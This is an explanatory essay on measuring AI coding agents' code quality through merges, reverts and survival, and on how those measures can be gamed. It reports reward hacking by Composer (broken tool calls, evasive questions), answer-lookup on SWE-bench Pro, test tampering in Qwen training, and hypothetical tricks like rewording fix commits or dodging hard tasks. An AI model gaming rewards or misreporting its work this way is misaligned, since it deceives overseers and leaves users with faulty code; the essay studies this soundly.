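Rahman and colleagues tested how much such errors could have affected their survival results. Removing the 16 requests that the audit had traced to people changed the hazard ratio for all agents only from 0.83 to 0.84. Keeping only the 136 that the audit had traced entirely to agents gave 0.89, with an interval too wide to be useful (0.64 to 1.23). They also recalculated their comparison across repositories, assuming that agents had written between 2.8% and 8.9% of the lines labeled human. The ratios stayed below 1 for both Devin and the supervised assistants. This is reassuring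 about code from mid-2025, but the calculation does not cover a project where AI writes most of the code labeled human.

A more lasting remedy is for coding tools to record who or what wrote each line as it is written. A researcher could also use human code from before agents existed, but that code would be older than the agents' code.

### Newer code and newer models

Faults in newer code have had less time to appear, which favours agents unless a study follows both groups for equal periods starting in the same weeks. Because the agent-written lines in their data were newer than the human-written ones, Xia and Miller repeated the survival analysis for August 2025 to May 2026, when both groups were well represented. The survival gap at 90, 180 and 270 days stayed in the same direction and was about the same size. In one stricter analysis, Farrag compares agent and human requests that people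 reviewed in the same repository in the same month.

Even with such adjustments, the studies of merged code describe agents that people have largely stopped using. Code that an agent writes in December 2026 will not have six months of history until June 2027, and by then many of the agent's users will have moved to another model. If newer agents are better, the studies will make current ones look worse than they are.

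An agent's model and tools can also change while its name stays the same. When the .NET engineer assigned those issues in October 2025, Copilot used Claude Sonnet 4.0 or 4.5 and could not test its changes on Windows, which prolonged the work on the cryptography library. A later version with access to Windows might do better on the same task even with the same model. A useful record would therefore list the agent's model and tools as well as its name.

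Evaluators could publish early results and update them. About half of Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' verified fixes came in the first week, so a one-week figure would be somewhat informative, but it would miss slower faults. Before relying on early figures, an evaluator should check whether older agents that did well after one week were still ahead after six months.

### Public projects and company code

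The studies that follow individual lines or pull requests after the merge rely almost entirely on public repositories, and usually on a selected group of them. Xia and Miller, for example, included only projects with sustained work by agents and dropped 17 that were too large to analyse.

This selection could bias the results in either direction. A company may require a colleague's approval for every change and have to maintain the code for years, which would encourage care. It may also set targets for output, and human review became thinner at the software firm that told its engineers to double their merged pull requests.

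Companies could apply the same methods to their own repositories. They may have better evidence than outside researchers, including records of failures that affected customers and logs of which tool wrote a change. Rahman and colleagues plan to repeat their survival analysis on closed-source projects.

### Assigning tasks at random

The strongest remedy is to let chance decide who does each task. In a trial on the invoice program and others like it:

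1. Maintainers describe each task and estimate its difficulty before they know who will do it.
2. They set aside any task that they would give only to a person or only to an agent.
3. A random draw assigns the remaining tasks, with equal numbers for agents and people at each level of difficulty.
4. The same people review all the changes, if possible without knowing who wrote them.
5. Researchers follow every task for the same period and check which changes needed a fix.

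With enough tasks, the two groups would be similar in difficulty, project and date, and in ways that nobody thought to measure. The draw would also show whether an agent or a person did each task, provided that people followed it. Researchers should keep each task in its original group, even if the agent gives up and Ben finishes the job. Moving such tasks to the human group would give it the tasks that agents found hardest.

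The result would apply to tasks that could reasonably go to either, which are the ones Ana has to decide about. It would not show how an agent would handle redesigning the tax rules if she would never give it that job.

Even with random assignment, reviewers may recognise an agent's style. Agent-written and human code also affect each other within one program. If the agent leaves a confusing function, a human developer may introduce a fault when building on it, and the fault will count against the human. Assigning whole projects at random would reduce this effect but require many more projects.

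The main practical obstacle to a trial is the number of tasks it would need. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues measured rates of verified fixes of 3.68% for agents and 2.34% for people. If those are the true rates, then by the formula used earlier for reverts, a trial would need about 2,500 merged tasks in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more to allow for similarities among tasks from the same project. The minimum total of about 5,000 is close to the 5,371 pull requests that people and Copilot together opened in `dotnet/runtime` in ten months, so a trial would need many projects to take part.

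None of the studies discussed so far randomly assigned real tasks to agents or people and then followed the merged code for months. Borg and colleagues' randomised experiment on maintainability came close, but it tested only one extension of one feature and mostly involved completion or chat tools. In a 2025 trial that Xia and Miller cite, Becker and colleagues randomly decided whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each of their tasks, and mainly measured how long the tasks took. A similar trial could also track the code from both groups of tasks after it is merged.

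A control group that works without AI may soon be too artificial to be useful. A trial could instead compare tasks that people delegate entirely to an agent with tasks that developers do using whatever tools they like. It could also randomly assign each task to one of two agents, which would need no human baseline.

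## Can these measures be gamed?

Random assignment protects a comparison from accidental differences between agents and people, but it doesn't stop anyone from working toward a better score. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people try to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, a legal paper on recommender systems, explains that people change their behavior in response to a measure, which invalidates the measurement.

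Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, gives the example of a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and starts grading students on how many they ask. The students then ask more questions, including ones that get in the way of learning. Code survival has the same weakness because, although reliable code may tend to last longer, making code last longer doesn't make it reliable.

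Companies that sell agents and teams that use them could both aim for a better score. Training can also unintentionally push a model toward scoring well on a measure. Researchers and companies have documented gaming in training and on benchmarks, but no one appears to have documented a case of deliberately gaming an agent's record of merges, reverts or code survival. Much of what follows about those records therefore relies on argument.

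### Companies in a ranking

Greptile, the code review firm that Gupta co-founded, ranks agents every month. These are some of the figures in the April 2026 edition of Greptile's *Agent leaderboard* (2026):

| Author | Files edited again within seven days | Critical faults flagged per 10,000 lines | Average review rounds before the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5.7% | 0.041 | 2.46 |
| Claude Code | 8.1% | 0.078 | 2.19 |
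| Cursor | 8.8% | 0.145 | 2.46 |
| Humans | 10.0% | 0.099 | 2.21 |
| Devin | 13.5% | 0.038 | 2.11 |

Codex also has the lowest revert rate and Devin the highest. The page highlights a winner in each of four categories. Codex and Devin win two each, so the companies behind them could both advertise a first place.

A company could raise its agent's ranking without improving the code it writes. Gupta explains that the seven-day figure counts a file only if a different author edits it again. Devin opens pull requests from its own bot account, so if the developer who assigned the task then edits the file, that counts as a different author. When a Codex user does the same, both edits may carry the user's name, and the file would not count. Greptile doesn't explain how it handles this case, but this difference could account for part of the gap between the two agents. If so, Devin's maker could lower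 Devin's churn by submitting work under its users' names.

Merge rates depend on similar details. LogicStar, which tracks agents' pull requests on GitHub, divides merged requests by closed ones, so a bad request that nobody closes doesn't lower the agent's rate. It also warns that Copilot opens a draft before anyone has approved the work, whereas Codex opens a request only after a person has approved it. Copilot's merge rate would rise if it also waited for approval. Amplifying, which runs another tracker called *Coding Agents*, cautions that a high merge rate combined with a low review rate means an agent is merging its own work. These are differences in how the products work, and neither LogicStar nor Amplifying accuses anyone of manipulation.

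Greptile has a commercial interest too, because it sells code review and benefits if readers believe that agents' code needs checking. It also builds its reviewer with software from Anthropic, which makes one of the ranked agents, according to Anthropic's *Greptile builds truly agentic code review with Claude Agent SDK*. Neither interest has an obvious effect on the results. Gupta concluded that agents' code was about as good as human code, and Greptile's reviewer flagged 2.34 ordinary bugs per 10,000 lines in Claude Code's work, compared with 1.94 in people's. But outsiders can't recalculate the figures, because they come from Greptile's customers.

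### Teams with targets

A target recently went wrong at Amazon, though it was for AI use, not code quality. The company had a leaderboard for tokens, the units of text that AI models process. Human Resources Director's *Amazon’s failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026) calls the leaderboard a failure. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive* reports that Amazon issued new guidelines in October 2026 telling engineers to stop chasing token counts.

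Code volume is just as easy to inflate. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes an organization where AI-generated code grew from about four million lines a year to a projected 15 million a month. A practitioner interviewed for the study could not say what the increase was worth. The study recommends using code volume as a diagnostic signal, not a goal. When the software firm ordered its engineers to double their merged pull requests, they did, but people reviewed a smaller share of the requests.

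A team would find it harder to meet a target for low reverts or long code survival by producing more code, but it could still game the target. If Ana's bonus depended on the agent's revert rate, she could delete its faulty code by hand instead of running `git revert`. Users would be no worse off, but the repository history wouldn't show these deletions as reverts.

### Training on what users keep

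Cursor uses a measure much like survival. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz define this measure, called Keep Rate, as the fraction of an agent's proposed code changes that remain in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. A low rate suggests that users had to correct the code themselves or ask the agent to try again. Cursor gives different users different versions of its harness, the software around the model, and compares their Keep Rates. It also has a language model read users' replies for likely signs of satisfaction, such as moving on to the next feature, or dissatisfaction, such as pasting in an error report.

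Keep Rate is measured from when the agent proposes a change, so it includes work that users discard before a commit, which a repository's history would miss. But Heule and Katz don't publish any Keep Rates or say how long the intervals are. *Evaluation-First*, a commentary on their post, notes that in a large project the rate may depend on how much attention users have to spare, because code that nobody has time to reread stays in place.

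Cursor has gone further and trained its own coding model, Composer, on users' reactions, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Reinforcement learning (RL) adjusts a model to make behavior that earned a higher numerical reward more likely. Cursor collects data from people's use of the current version, turns their reactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases it again. The cycle takes about five hours.

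In a comparison on real users, training increased the persistence rate of the agent's edits by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13%. The post omits the full reward formula and how long an edit had to last to count as persisting.

It does report two cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns a better reward without doing what its developers wanted:

- Composer sometimes has to call a tool, for example to read a file. Cursor originally threw out training examples with invalid tool calls. Composer learned to make a broken call on tasks where it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.
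- Part of the reward came from the edits the model made. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

These are the clearest observed cases of gaming a measure close to survival. In both cases, the model avoided difficult work. Neither case shows a model making its code hard to change so that it will last.

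Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with among real users than in a simulation, because real users are trying to get something done. This is plausible for faults that users notice quickly. But Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, and the wrong invoice dates were discovered after four weeks. An agent trained this way would have earned its full reward for the faulty line. Waiting longer is difficult for Cursor, which could release more than 400 new versions in the time it takes to measure 90-day survival.

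*The road to better completions* explains that GitHub originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate for Copilot's code completions, then realized that this could favor large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It began to optimize for other measures as well, including the number of characters that users accept and keep. An early model trained with reinforcement learning then wrote overlong completions with too many comments, so GitHub added a penalty for them. GitHub doesn't say which part of the reward caused this. Comments don't affect how a program runs, so people rarely have a reason to remove them, and an agent could raise its line survival by padding its code with them.

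### How could each score rise?

The table lists ways to improve each measure without writing better code, and the evidence that they happen.

| Measure | How it could improve | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | The agent writes code that people are afraid to edit, or puts it in new files that nobody opens | Argument only |
| Churn | People delay corrections until the two-week window has closed | Argument only |
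| Revert rate | People repair or delete faulty code in ordinary commits | Normal practice, but no known case of doing it for the score |
| Bug fixes | Commit messages describe fixes as tidying or improvements | Wording has distorted counts by accident |
| Any rate | The agent avoids hard tasks | Observed in training |
| Any rate | Failed work loses its agent label | Labels do go missing, but no known case of removing them for the score |

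Good design and gaming can look the same in a repository. Suppose Ana asks for a fee on late payments. The agent could add the fee to the function that calculates the total, which Ben edits most months, or write a new file, `late_fees.py`. A separate file may be the better design. But an agent trained to maximize how long its lines survive might choose it even if this meant copying the tax rules. When the tax changes, Ben would update the original function and might not know about the copy. If he missed it, the agent's lines would survive but customers would get the wrong total.

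Bug counts can be gamed because agents write many of the commit messages that researchers classify. The false matches for "auth" showed that wording can change a result even when nobody intends it to. If a company trained its agent to write "Improve date handling" instead of "Fix wrong date", bug fixes in thousands of projects would look like general improvements. A language model that read only the messages could make the same mistake as a keyword search.

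Avoiding hard tasks improves every rate. An earlier Cursor model, Tab, shows how large the effect can be, although it only predicts a developer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the principle with a simplified reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is:

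```
0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25
```

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Suppose the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300. The new one would make 790, and at an acceptance rate of 38.4%, users would accept 303. The acceptance rate rose, but the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed.

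Cursor intended this result, and it probably helped users, since unwanted suggestions are distracting. But when an agent declines a task, someone still has to do the work.

A merge rate can also penalize an agent for attempting more. According to Cursor, about a third of one-message conversations with its cloud agents in June 2026 led to a pull request, compared with more than four in five conversations of 12 or more messages. People merged 67% of the pull requests from the short conversations and 59% of those from the long ones. The long conversations therefore had a lower merge rate but produced more merged pull requests, at least 47 per 100 conversations compared with about 22.

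Losing labels has a double effect, because the failures move into the human baseline. Suppose agents and people each make 100 changes, and six of the agents' changes and four of the people's later need a fix. If the tool adds its label only when the agent finishes without help, the label may be missing from four of the six faulty changes:

| | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| True share that needed a fix | 6 of 100 (6%) | 4 of 100 (4%) |
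| Recorded share | 2 of 96 (2.1%) | 8 of 104 (7.7%) |

The agents' code really needed 1.5 times as many fixes as human code, but the record would show about a quarter as many.

### Is a benchmark easier to game?

Benchmark gaming is common and sometimes extensive. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, another Cursor post, by Jain, describes a study in which a model audited 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro. In 63% of the successful attempts, the agent retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. Usually it found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the web. In other cases it searched the repository's stored history for the later commit that fixed the bug.

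Jain then removed the history and blocked most internet access. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. Opus 4.8's score fell by much less than the share of answers it had looked up, which suggests it could have solved about three-quarters of those tasks without help. Cursor promotes its private benchmark as an alternative, but the finding is more believable because Cursor also reported that its own model had the largest drop on this one.

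Agents can look up the answers to a benchmark's tasks only because those tasks have already been solved. The US standards institute NIST points out that an agent fixing real software can't look ahead and copy someone else's solution to the same problem.

Faking a good record in an active project would take months, and the agent couldn't stop other contributors from rewriting its code for their own reasons. It would be much easier in a project that one person controls. The owner could let an agent merge hundreds of harmless changes and then leave them alone, which would give the agent an excellent record for merges, reverts and code survival. This is only a possibility, but researchers should consider it if they include small or abandoned repositories.

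However, repository history is harder to audit than a benchmark. Nobody can rerun the invoice program's last four weeks with a different agent and the same users, whereas Jain could repeat the same tasks under stricter conditions and measure the difference. And if an agent's commit messages rarely contain the word "fix", an auditor has to work out whether the agent makes few mistakes or describes its fixes in other words.

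### Which defences would work?

Using several measures helps if they fail in different ways. Cursor caught Composer's habit of asking questions because it was also monitoring how often the model made edits. GitHub now evaluates its completions by many measures, including acceptance, retained characters and speed. In the late-fee example, a check for duplicated code could reveal the copied tax rules that had scored well on survival.

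But Manheim warns that adding measures does little good if people can exploit all of them in the same way. Survival, revert rates and bug tracing all rely on the label that marks code as the agent's, so an agent scores better on all three if someone removes the label from its failed work or if it declines hard tasks. An evaluator therefore needs to count every task people gave the agent, including those it declined or abandoned, and report how many ended in merged code that needed no fix. Most repositories don't contain that information.

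The platform or tool could record an agent's involvement when a task begins, before anyone knows how the work will turn out. This would be much better than relying on a line in a commit message that users can delete. It would not remove every conflict of interest, since Microsoft owns GitHub and sells Copilot. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a paper on AI code review, cites a result by Burnat and Davidson that a metric is open to manipulation when the audited party controls what it measures. The paper also cites NIST's risk framework, which calls for regular assessments by independent assessors or by experts who were not front-line developers of the system. Platforms would need to let outsiders check their records.

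Reviewers can catch what automatic measures miss by checking samples by hand, if they look in the right places. In the missing-labels example, a random sample of 100 "human" changes would contain about four of the agent's failures. Checking only the eight that needed a fix against the tool's logs, if available, would show that half came from the agent. Reviewers could also read a sample of long-lived functions and judge whether people left them alone because they worked or because they were hard to understand. Checking by hand is slow, and reviewers disagree, as METR's maintainers did.

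Monitoring how agents work during training can help reduce cheating. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team, describes agents that had learned to pass tests by retrieving solutions or tampering with the tests. After the team filtered out poor tasks and began monitoring the agents' actions, the share of tasks solved by cheating on three versions of SWE-bench fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share solved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The team still concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve. It regards users as the most faithful judges of an agent's work, but users can't judge faults they haven't noticed.

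The remaining defence is to keep some measures out of both training and targets. That includes not using them to choose which version to release. If Cursor tested 50 versions of its agent and always released the one with the highest Keep Rate, it would be optimizing for Keep Rate even if no model had been trained on it.

An outside evaluator could announce that it will track merged code but choose the period at random afterward, say between one month and a year. Without a known deadline, no one could time corrections to fall just after it. Manheim notes that secrecy and randomness can seem unfair to the people being measured, and that a secret measure loses its value as they work out what it rewards. Setting a passing standard instead of ranking agents would reduce the incentive to cheat. If every agent with fewer than five reverts per thousand merges passed, an agent with two would gain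 nothing by hiding one, though an agent with six could still pass by hiding two.
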